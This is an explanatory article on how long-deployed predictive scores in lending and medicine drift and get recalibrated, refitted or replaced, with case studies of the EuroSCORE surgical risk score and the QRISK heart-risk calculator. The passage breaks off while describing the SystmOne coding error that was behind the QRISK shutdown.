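# Maintaining and retiring predictive systems that stay deployed for decades

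## How predictive scores work and how they go out of date

A predictive score is a number that a fixed rule computes from recorded facts to estimate something unknown, usually a future event. Banks use scores to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will survive an operation, and tax authorities to pick out returns that probably understate income. Some of these rules stay in daily use for decades, often after their builders have moved on. Maintaining a score means checking it against actual outcomes and correcting it. Retiring, or decommissioning, a score means taking it out of use along with its copies and the things that depend on it.

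The builders of a score start from past cases whose outcomes they know. A lender might take 50,000 loans made between 2015 and 2018, with each borrower's income, debts and late payments, and whether the borrower defaulted. A statistical procedure then fits the score, which means it searches for the weights on those facts that come closest to reproducing the recorded outcomes. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results to a constant (the intercept) and converts the total into a probability.

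Developers then fix the weights and write them into a program, so an applicant in 2030 is scored with weights based on cases from 2015 to 2018. With fixed weights, two people with the same facts get the same score, and an auditor can recompute it years later. But continuing to use those weights assumes that new cases behave like the old ones.

### Ranking and probability

People judge a score on two qualities, and it can do well on one and fail on the other. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that it takes every possible pair of one case that had the outcome and one that did not, and gives the share of pairs in which the first got the higher probability. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better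 than chance. Many papers call this measure the "area under the curve", or AUC.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten loans with a predicted default risk of 10% will default. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number predicted. A ratio of 1 means the two numbers match.

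A hypothetical lender makes 1,000 loans. Its score gives each loan a different probability of default, and the probabilities add up to 100, so the lender expects 100 defaults. In the first year exactly 100 borrowers default, and they are the 100 with the highest scores. The C-statistic and the observed-to-expected ratio are both 1. Five years later the economy has improved. The lender makes another 1,000 loans with the same spread of probabilities and again expects 100 defaults, but only the 50 highest-scoring loans default. The ranking is still perfect, so the C-statistic is still 1. The observed-to-expected ratio, however, has fallen to 0.5, because the predicted default rate is 10% and the actual rate is 5%.

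When a score overstates risk but still ranks applicants correctly, the effect depends on how the lender uses it. A lender that accepts the safest 900 of every 1,000 applicants loses nothing. One that refuses everybody with a predicted risk above 10% turns away good customers, and one that sets interest rates by predicted risk overcharges.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on 2 million patients. The formulas ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with C-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2-2011 selected 110. Choosing a formula by its ranking alone would therefore have nearly doubled the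 number of men selected for treatment. According to the same paper, researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

Predicted probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. When the slope is below 1, the probabilities are too high for risky cases and too low for safe ones.

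### How a running score goes wrong

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time caused by changes in the world, the data or the use of the score, and it can happen even if the score itself stays the same.

The most obvious cause of drift is a change in the population. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues, who built several models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients up to 2012. The C-statistics stayed around 0.75, but the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, later patients were older and took more medicines, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. This happened to neural networks and random forests as well as logistic regression, so more flexible methods did not prevent the drift. EuroSCORE, a surgical risk score, also came to overestimate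 risk, and by a wider margin. By the end of the period studied, its average predicted mortality was 7.6%, while observed mortality was 2.8%.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Its builders fitted version 2.5 on 2016 records, and the agency deployed it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recomputed the score for more than 5 million veterans a year. The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2021. The AUC held steady, but the predicted probabilities in the top risk groups were inaccurate. Among the top tenth, whom the agency treats as high-risk, the share with the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimated that false alarms increased by 18,288 people.

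Part of this happens because the agency converts each probability into a percentile. The top tenth always contains a tenth of all veterans, however healthy they are, so when fewer people fall ill, more of that tenth are false alarms. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The share of the top tenth who had the outcome then dropped from 18.4% for the 2018 scores to 15.7% for the 2019 scores, and to 14.3% a year later. The pandemic explains only part of this drop, since the period the researchers use to isolate its effect accounts for 7,122 of the 18,288 extra false alarms. Annual checks would have found little for three years and then a large loss in one year.

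The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change, which researchers often call concept drift. The same input then predicts a different level of risk than it used to. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) found that some risk factors, such as the urgency of an operation, kept roughly the same weight over the years. But weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than a model that was never updated assigned to them. This is harder to correct than a general fall in risk, because no single adjustment applied to every patient will fix it.

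Scores also go out of date when the way their inputs are recorded changes. When a laboratory changes its test kit or a hospital buys new scanners, the same patient can yield a different value. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, protocols and image-reconstruction methods among the causes of decay. Changes in coding can have the same effect without any new equipment. The veterans' score counts recent office visits, and when appointments move to the telephone, a low count is no longer a sign of good health.

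Finally, the software around the score changes. A field gets a new name, a feed arrives an hour later, or an upgrade fills blanks with zeros, and the score is still calculated from whatever data arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the best recent measurements of this, from four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, observed for 18 to 24 months with their weights, thresholds and purpose unchanged. One of them predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its C-statistic fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards, and its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. Over the same months, more of its inputs were missing at the moment of prediction, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Across the four systems, indicators of missing, late or unavailable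 data accounted for roughly four times as much of the calibration loss as changes in the patients did.

Those are correlations from four anonymous systems at a single institution. Calibration usually declines before ranking ability, but not always. One imaging-based system's ranking ability fell substantially, from 0.86 to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell only to 0.89. Monitoring calibration alone would therefore be a mistake.

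### When the prediction changes the outcome

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast a rain forecast, which does not affect the rain, with a forecast of rising oil prices, which can prompt buying that raises them. Most scores in hospitals and banks are like the oil forecast, because people compute them in order to act on them, and those actions can change the outcome being predicted.

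The main example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As an invented illustration, the score gives 100 patients a 30% risk each, and 30 of them would have had the crisis without any warning. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and steroids early, and only 15 do. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, the same as the lender's, but here it is low because the score worked. A score that helps prevent the crises it predicts will look wrong, and the better the treatment, the worse it will look. If someone refits the model on these patients, it will assign a 15% risk to the same warning signs. That may be below the alarm threshold, in which case doctors would no longer get the warning that prompts early treatment.

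Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies a scarce life-support machine to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for one group of transplant patients, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After the next update, the model predicts 0% for that group. Every check against the data then confirms the prediction, even for patients the machine would have saved.

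van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this is more than a curiosity. Their setting is deliberately simple: one yes-or-no fact about the patient, one treatment, and a past in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Suppose a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, and predicts survival from how slowly the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours happen to respond better to radiotherapy. The policy therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would gain most, they die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the C-statistic goes up. In other arrangements a rise means that the policy is helping. The direction of the change is uninterpretable without knowing whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

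They also proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated on historical data and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it for treatment decisions is useless for those decisions. The outcome rate at each predicted level is the same before and after, so the decisions the model changed made no difference to patients' outcomes.

The two systems in Kopanitsa's study whose calibration decayed most were the ones that put patients on an escalation list or sent live alerts to the ward. The study tracked whether staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, but its indicators don't cover the treatment that followed. Some of the apparent decay could therefore be due to staff successfully preventing the predicted outcomes.

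Acting on a score also complicates revalidation, which means testing a score already in use against recent outcomes. The checker needs a record of who received what because of the score, as well as the outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, and models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment. They concede that the trials are slow and expensive, and that a model may be out of date by the time the results are available.

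### Four remedies, from cheap to expensive

Recalibration adjusts a score's output to match current rates without changing how it weighs the inputs. The standard form is

logit(p new) = a + b × logit(p old)

Here p old is the probability the score gives now and p new is the corrected one. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 10%, or odds of one to nine, has a logit of about −2.2. The number a moves every prediction up or down, while b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. To find a and b, the maintainer collects recent cases with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with the old score's logit as its only input, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* describes.

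The same calculation also shows how a score is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated score yields a = 0 and b = 1, according to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*. An a below 0 indicates overprediction, and a b below 1 indicates overconfidence. With b at 1, an a of −0.75 lowers a predicted 10% to 5%, but lowers 40% to 24% rather than 20% because the formula works on odds. With a at 0 and b at 0.71, a predicted 90% becomes 83% and 10% becomes 17%.

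As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the cases. That is fine for the invented lender, whose ranking was perfect, but recalibration can't help a score that ranks badly. It also doesn't help the veterans' score, which is a percentile and so depends only on order, as Kolla and colleagues point out.

Refitting a model means estimating its weights again from newer data. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updates one model of success in fertility treatment in three ways. Comparing four of the model's coefficients is enough to show how the updates differ.

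| | Original | New intercept only | Recalibrated | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injection rather than standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Recalibration multiplies every weight by the same factor, b in the formula, which is about 0.74 here. Refitting lets each weight change by a different amount. When the model is refitted to the new patients, sperm injection, which raised the predicted chance of a birth in the original model, makes almost no difference, and the weight for male infertility changes sign.

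Refitting needs many more outcomes than recalibration because it estimates every weight instead of two numbers, and the extra accuracy can be small. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested both methods on a model that predicts the outcomes of uncertain early pregnancies. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better). On later patients, the original model scored 0.172, the recalibrated model 0.158 and the refitted model 0.157, though a statistical test still favoured refitting. Adding the level of the hormone progesterone as an input lowered the score to 0.150.

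That last step comes close to redevelopment, the third remedy, which means building a new score with new inputs and perhaps a new method or a new definition of the outcome. The statistics are the smaller part of the work. Staff have to start recording the new inputs and wait for enough outcomes to accumulate. Then they have to revisit every dependency, meaning any product, contract, rule or other model that uses the score's output and breaks or shifts if the score changes.

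Switching off a program at the end of its life costs nothing, but finding its copies and replacing the outputs that other systems used can cost more than building a successor. Maintainers can also retire a score too early, and the sepsis model, with its ratio of 0.5, would be an obvious candidate for this mistake.

Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends setting thresholds in advance and updating the intercept and slope before moving on to partial or full retraining. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* adds that plans for a model should include its replacement from the start. All of this sensible advice assumes that someone is monitoring the model.

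### Why nobody notices

Silent degradation is a loss of accuracy that produces no error message and that nobody is assigned to detect. Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, as when a page does not load or a payment bounces. A drifting score is still a number between 0 and 1, and 12% looks as reasonable as 6%. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual checks on speed, availability and error rates can all pass while predictions get worse.

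Figures built on the score can also hide a loss of accuracy. The veterans' agency tracks the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit, which barely changed between 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%). Over the same period, the proportion of high-risk patients who were not hospitalised and did not die within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

Checking whether a score is still accurate requires records of what actually happened, and these come late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay ranged from a day for intensive-care transfers to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Loans take years to go bad. Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that report missing or late outcomes as an obstacle to monitoring.

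A partial workaround is to monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. Kopanitsa found that changes in missing and late data came before or alongside changes in calibration, which makes them a plausible early warning. However, a change in the inputs does not prove a loss of accuracy. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the veterans' model without the inputs that had shifted most, it drifted just as much.

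The remaining reason is that a score often stays in use after people have lost the knowledge behind its weights, such as why the builders left out a variable, which codes they counted as a late payment, and where they knew the score was weak. A successor who finds a ratio of 0.5 needs that knowledge to tell a changed population from a broken data feed. Often there is no successor, because the builders handed the score to a department that uses it and regards it as finished. Bank supervisors and some AI laws require monitoring, but someone still has to do it. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources reported unclear ownership and missing skills, one fewer than reported the most common problem, the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause.

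An owner who wants to monitor a system better cannot simply buy a proven method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes a lack of trusted standards, the expense of following a system over a long period, and uncertainty about how to tell when a model is out of date. Of the 78 monitoring tools and approaches that Naveed and colleagues examined, 45 had no formal evaluation and nine had been tested in live use.

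## EuroSCORE, a surgical risk score that lost its calibration

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after a heart operation. Hospitals in eight European countries collected its data between September and December 1995. *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* (Prins, Jonker and colleagues, 2012) reports a final sample of 13,302 patients from 128 centres. The developers kept 17 risk factors that a hospital can know before operating, such as the patient's age, any earlier heart operation, and whether the new one is an emergency.

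The additive version of EuroSCORE, published in 1999, gives each risk factor a whole number of points that a doctor can add up at the bedside. The points are rounded weights from a logistic regression, and for some combinations of risk factors the total is too low. A second version, published in 2003, uses the full regression equation. It needs a calculator but predicts better for high-risk patients. Most of the drift described here concerns this logistic version.

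Surgeons quote the probability to patients who are deciding whether to have an operation. Auditors compare hospitals and surgeons by their observed-to-expected ratios. Both uses need good calibration as well as good ranking.

### Ten years of British operations

Surgeons who used the score were the first to check it. *The logistic EuroSCORE in cardiac surgery* (Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues, 2006) covered 9,995 patients who had heart surgery in the National Health Service centres of northwest England between April 2002 and March 2004. The score predicted a mortality of 5.7%, but the actual figure was 3.3%. The paper recommended recalibrating the score before using it for reassurance about outcomes. In the same year, Keogh's *Logistic, additive or historical* (2006) concluded that neither the additive nor the logistic version was still robust enough to compare individual surgeons. Ben Bridgewater,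 who co-wrote the northwest England paper, was also in the group defining Britain's national audit of heart surgery, so the warning could reach that group directly.

The score stayed in use, and the gap between predicted and actual mortality widened. Researchers later tracked the logistic version's performance in 317,292 operations in England and Wales from April 2001 to March 2011, using the database of the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery in Great Britain and Ireland. Over that period, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.37. Discrimination held throughout, with a C-statistic between 0.79 and 0.85, so checking only how well the score ranked patients by risk would not have revealed the problem.

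The predictions rose because the patients changed. Their mean age went from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share of operations that were coronary bypass alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%, which left a larger share of riskier operations. These patients were riskier than the earlier ones, as their scores indicated. But surgery and aftercare had also improved, so a patient with given risk factors was less likely to die in 2011 than in 2001. EuroSCORE has no input for the quality of care, so its effect is included in the intercept, which was still based on the hospitals of 1995. The researchers found that failing to adjust for this falling baseline risk accounted for a considerable part of the lost calibration.

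The gap between predicted and observed mortality was widest among older patients. According to *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of British operations from 2002 to 2016, the mean logistic EuroSCORE of patients aged 70 to 79 rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Among patients aged 80 and over, the mean score in the study's last year was 15.0% and mortality was 4.4%.

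Some of the rise in predicted risk could also come from more thorough or more generous recording of risk factors. Samer Nashef, who led the EuroSCORE project, told a conference in 2011 that all models are subject to gaming. But age is hard to falsify, and the fall in deaths does not depend on how risk factors were recorded.

### The repair by hand

*Methods for updating a risk prediction model for cardiac surgery* (2019), a statistical primer, covers five methods. The simplest is to recalibrate only the intercept, the a in the earlier formula, which shifts every patient's predicted log-odds by the same amount. The British averages are enough to estimate this shift roughly.

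A probability of 7.6% has odds of 0.076/0.924, or 0.082, and a log-odds of −2.50. A probability of 2.8% has odds of 0.029 and a log-odds of −3.55. The log-odds shift by about −1.05, which is equivalent to dividing every patient's odds by 2.9. A patient whose surgeon quoted a 10% risk had odds of 0.111. Dividing by 2.9 gives odds of 0.038, or a risk of about 3.7%.

This calculation is approximate because it uses only the average prediction. The logistic curve bends, so shifting the average gives a different result from shifting every prediction and then averaging. In an invented hospital where 90 patients have a predicted risk of 3% and ten have 49%, the average is 7.6%, as in Britain. Shifting each patient's log-odds by −1.05 lowers the average to 3.5%, which is still above 2.8%. Reaching 2.8% takes a shift of about −1.31, and the patient who was quoted 10% should then have heard 2.9%. Risk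 is more unevenly spread in this example than in a real hospital, but the error always runs in this direction. A maintainer who has the individual records can avoid it by estimating the shift with a regression.

The builders of the score recommend something quicker. Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, tell each unit to multiply the predicted risk by its own recent observed-to-expected ratio, calculated from at least a year's operations. For most patients this gives nearly the same answer as the shift in log-odds. For the sickest it does not:

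| Risk quoted | After a shift of −1.05 | Multiplied by 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 19% | 15% |
| 80% | 58% | 30% |

A hospital cannot tell from averages which column is more accurate. It would have to look at the outcomes of its highest-risk patients, and it has few of them.

### Almost every surgeon looked better than expected

When a score predicts too many deaths, nearly everyone judged by it appears to do well. Suppose that in 2011 a surgeon operated on 200 patients with the average British mix of risks, and ten of them died. EuroSCORE would have predicted 15.2 deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.66, and the surgeon seems to have done a third better than expected. At the actual national mortality of 2.8%, the expected number of deaths is 5.6 and the ratio is 1.8. The ten deaths might still be bad luck, but a hospital relying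 on EuroSCORE would have had no reason to investigate them.

Something similar happened at a heart institute in Ottawa, where eight surgeons operated on 3,818 patients between 2006 and 2009. The logistic EuroSCORE predicted a mortality of 7.7%, but actual mortality was 3.25%, so the risk-adjusted mortality of all eight surgeons came out too low. After researchers recalibrated the score, two of the eight had rates above the hospital's average.

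An auditor could keep the score unchanged and compare each surgeon's ratio with the national ratio of 0.37 instead of with 1. That removes most of the advantage surgeons get from the score's overprediction. It works less well for surgeons who specialise, because the score overpredicted by different amounts for different kinds of operation, as Bhatti and colleagues found. A surgeon who mainly did the kind with the largest error would still look better than equally skilled colleagues.

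The error could also change which treatment a patient got. Doctors at the time were offering a new procedure to patients for whom ordinary surgery was too dangerous, replacing the aortic valve through a blood vessel without opening the chest. A surgeon at the 2011 conference complained of the problems EuroSCORE had caused, and Nashef acknowledged that the criticism concerned the selection of these patients in particular. If a hospital reserves a new procedure for patients with a surgical risk above 20%, an inflated score lets in patients whose real risk is much lower. Nashef and colleagues advise dividing the threshold by the unit's own ratio, so a unit with a ratio of 0.5 would require a score of 40%. At the British ratio of 0.37, the score would have to be 54%.

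A low ratio of observed to predicted deaths is also good news. Nashef and colleagues rightly took the fall in risk-adjusted mortality, by about half since the 1990s, as powerful evidence of better care, but the same fall made the score unfit for judging current work.

### Refitting every year or updating every month

Hickey and colleagues used the British data to test how often a score like this should be updated. Slides on the same project, *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013), describe the four options, all of which use EuroSCORE's risk factors.

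One option is to fit the model once, on a year of data, and leave it unchanged. Another is to refit it at regular intervals, such as every year, using only the data since the last refit. A third is to use a rolling window, refitting the model every year on the latest two years of data, so that each year of data is used twice. The last, dynamic logistic regression, treats each weight as a quantity that changes a little from month to month. Each month, the program uses the new operations to update its previous estimate of every weight, changing it more when the new data are more informative.

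Researchers trained the models on operations from 2001 and 2002 and updated them up to 2011, using 316,713 records from 37 hospitals. The intercept fell steadily. A model that is never updated keeps its original intercept, whereas one refitted yearly follows the decline in steps. They concluded that a score must be either refitted periodically or replaced with a dynamic model, and that "doing nothing is not an option".

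They preferred the dynamic version, which changes smoothly and draws on older data as well as new. This matters for rare conditions because a year of operations may include only a few patients with a ruptured wall between the heart's chambers, and a weight estimated from so few will vary widely from one refit to the next. The dynamic version requires more complicated statistics and, as they concede, a concerted effort to put into practice, while a yearly refit needs only ordinary regression and a scheduled date.

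The comparison tracked the weights, so it did not show which updating schedule predicts deaths best. *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling* (2016) tested six ways of continuously updating EuroSCORE on Dutch operations from 2007 to 2012, and later tests on British heart surgery found no single updating strategy clearly better than the others. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023), van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues report that dynamic methods have still not reached the models that doctors use, and suspect that weak links between clinical researchers and methodologists are the reason.

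An old score is also worth calculating alongside the updated one, because it can show change over time. If statisticians refit the score every year on national data, the average surgeon's ratio of observed to predicted deaths will be about 1 every year. That ratio is right for comparing surgeons in the same year, but it can't show that heart surgery became much safer over the decade.

### The replacement of 2012

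The project team chose to rebuild the score. From May to July 2010, 154 hospitals in 43 countries entered their patients on a website, and 22,381 cases remained after data cleaning. Observed mortality was 3.9%. The old additive version predicted 5.8% and the logistic version 7.57%, though both still ranked patients well by risk, with C-statistics of 0.79.

EuroSCORE II, published in 2012, changed the inputs as well as the weights. The old score defined unstable angina by an outdated drug treatment, and it gave a single valve replacement the same risk as a double valve replacement with three bypasses. The new one grades operations by the number of major procedures. It has four levels each for kidney function and urgency, and it adds diabetes treated with insulin. The team dropped ruptured heart wall as an input because only two of the 22,381 patients had one. They also left out a promising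 blood marker of heart strain, which only 7.3% of patients had on record.

The developers set aside a random quarter of the patients to test the new score. Predicted mortality in this group was 3.95% and actual mortality was 4.18%, with a C-statistic of 0.81. These results are good, but the test patients had their operations in the same 12 weeks, and mostly in the same hospitals, as the patients used to set the weights. The test therefore could not detect drift or a poor fit in hospitals that did not volunteer.

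The team wanted to know who had died within 30 or 90 days, but they had the 30-day status of only 56.6% of patients and the 90-day status of 44.4%, so the score predicts only death in the hospital where the operation took place. Among patients with 90-day data, 4.8% died in that hospital, and also counting deaths up to 90 days raised the figure to 6.3%. A hospital that discharges patients sooner, or moves them to another hospital to recover, therefore records fewer deaths even if the same number of patients die.

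### Too high in the Netherlands, too low in the Andes

van Dijk and colleagues checked EuroSCORE II on 103,404 Dutch procedures from 2013 to 2019, in three-month blocks. The C-statistic was between 0.82 and 0.89. Predicted mortality ranged from 3.4% to 4.2% and observed mortality from 1.9% to 3.6%, and the observed-to-expected ratio ran from 0.50 to 0.95. The score overestimated deaths for every major type of operation.

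EuroSCORE II seems to have overestimated deaths in the Netherlands from the start. Unlike in Britain, the overestimation did not get worse, even though the patient population changed considerably, with planned surgery falling from 75% of procedures to 54%. The model reflects the average of 154 volunteer hospitals, where 3.9% of patients died, compared with 2.8% in Dutch hospitals.

The new inputs were also often missing from the Dutch records. The grade of breathlessness was missing for 30.2% of patients and the answer to the mobility question for 20.2%, and 35.7% of patients lacked at least one item. The researchers had to fill the gaps statistically. Far fewer values had been missing in Dutch studies of the first EuroSCORE.

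In other places EuroSCORE II predicts too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, published in October 2026, covers 1,486 patients at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. Among patients with a predicted risk below 2%, EuroSCORE II predicted that 1.3% would die, and 3.1% did. In the three higher risk bands, observed deaths were between 1.96 and 2.79 times the predicted number. The study cannot separate the effect of altitude from the effects of sicker patients or different care, and most of the deaths followed urgent operations.

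*Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, from August 2026, found an observed-to-expected mortality ratio of 1.46 among patients having a repeat heart operation, with a C-statistic of 0.80. *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, from September 2026, counted 44 deaths where the score predicted about 31. The calibration slope in the second study was 1.008, very close to the ideal of 1, so adding 0.385 to every patient's log-odds would correct the predicted probabilities. The British correction adjusted predictions in the opposite direction, downward.

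Not all recent results show this. The predictions matched the outcomes well in a Hong Kong cohort from April 2026. *Prediction of mortality based on the EuroSCORE II model*, from December 2025, reports a ratio of 0.82 and calls it a slight underestimation of risk, but a ratio below 1 means overestimation. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues, 2026) reviews the validations and finds that they more often report underestimation, though several report overestimation.

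Calibration depends on the outcome being predicted as well as the place. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026) re-estimated the weights on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and tested them on 16,374 Swedish ones, where they were better calibrated than the originals. According to a summary on CTSNet, a website for heart surgeons, the original score tended to underpredict deaths among high-risk patients. Dutch hospitals had earlier found that it overpredicted deaths after bypass surgery, but they were counting deaths in hospital. More patients have died by 120 days, so the same score can be too high for hospital deaths and too low for 120-day deaths.

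No single new intercept could suit both Amsterdam and a hospital in the Andes. A global score can rank patients by risk, but each country or hospital then has to set the overall level of predicted risk from its own outcomes, as Nashef and colleagues advised in 2012. This only helps hospitals that keep good records and have someone to redo the calculation every year.

### EuroSCORE 3 and the old calculators

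Nashef and colleagues wrote that "no model is future-proof" and that work on a third version had begun. Selected hospitals were to supply data continuously so that the team would know when an update was due. This would have given the score ongoing monitoring by its developers, which it had lacked since 1999.

As of 2026, the third version has not appeared. According to the EuroSCORE website, the model's calibration has drifted and, "twelve years on" from the 2010 data collection, it needs recalibrating again. Van Dijk and colleagues had already consulted that page in November 2022 and quoted it in their 2023 paper. The page still asks hospitals to register interest in contributing data, and Royal Papworth Hospital, which looks after the score, is seeking partners to support its development.

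No one has retired the first version either. The site's front page links to the EuroSCORE II calculator and lists the original additive and logistic calculators as also available. *Unit and outcome data*, an undated page from SCTS, the British heart surgeons' society, still describes the 1999 additive model as "now well established".

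## QRISK, yearly refitting and a seven-year software error

EuroSCORE's developers collected data twice, 15 years apart, while QRISK's developers had new data every year and used it. QRISK estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) in England use it mainly to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. NHS England, which runs the health service, set out the thresholds in *QRISK2 review process* (Geddes, 2016), a letter to practices. Until 2014 the national guideline recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 20%. Since then it has recommended them above 10% if lifestyle changes don't work or don't suit the patient.

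### A yearly update from live records

Julia Hippisley-Cox, a professor at Nottingham University, founded the QResearch database of general practice records in 2002. According to REF 2021's *Impact case study*, British doctors were using the Framingham score at the time, which came from a comparatively small American study. The first QRISK followed in 2007 and QRISK2 in 2008.

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) report in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* that they adjusted QRISK2 every year to the latest version of the database, to keep up with falling rates of heart disease, changes in smoking and weight, and better record-keeping. Some updates went well beyond recalibration, extending the age range from 35–74 to 25–84, giving type 1 diabetes its own weight and replacing two levels of smoking with five.

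This took little extra work because the data already existed. GPs record blood pressure, smoking and diagnoses during ordinary care, and practices that contribute to QResearch upload these records. The database links each patient to hospital admissions and death records, so researchers don't have to collect most outcomes separately. The QRISK3 team estimated the weights on 7.9 million patients from 981 practices and tested them on 2.7 million from another 328. The first group had 363,565 new cases of heart disease or stroke. The EuroSCORE II team had about 22,000 patients in total.

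However, only about a quarter of the patients had a cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking status all in their routine records, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values statistically.

The yearly updates appear to have stopped. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) still described an update "usually every April", but in 2026 the official QRISK website carries a version labelled QRISK3-2018. In 2024 the owners of ClinRisk, which licensed the score, gave the company to a charity, Endeavour Health, and it became Endeavour Predict.

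### The fault in SystmOne

The QRISK calculator is usually built into a GP's records software and reads a patient's details from their file, where each diagnosis has a code. QRISK2 used a dictionary of codes called Read 2, but TPP's records software, SystmOne, used another called CTV3, so every Read 2 code needed a CTV3 equivalent.

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were already missing from the tool before TPP built it into SystmOne, and that errors in matching the two dictionaries made the problem worse.

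A calculator that doesn't recognise a code will normally treat the patient as free of the condition, and the score it gives still looks plausible. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues list a 55-year-old woman who smokes 10 to 19 cigarettes a day and has a family history of early heart disease. With QRISK2's inputs her risk is 11%. In their model, a family history multiplies a woman's rate of heart disease and stroke by 1.59. If the calculator missed it, her risk would come out at

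1 − (1 − 0.11)^(1/1.59) = 0.07

or about 7%. The figure is rough, because the effect of family history changes with age, but the error would move her from above the 10% threshold to below it. A code matched to the wrong condition could do the opposite to a healthy patient.

Some of the errors dated from 2009. They affected scores that the calculator filled in from the patient's record, and also the searches that practices ran to find high-risk patients. A GP who cleared the form and typed everything in got the correct score, and so did anyone who used the QRISK website.

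### From pop-up warnings to a shutdown

NHS England's letter dates TPP's discovery to April 2016, but GP leaders told the doctors' magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). GPs learned the size of the problem on 29 April, when they received lists of patients who might be missing a statin or taking one unnecessarily. The first lists went back only to October 2015 and had around 20 patients per GP partner, according to Pulse.

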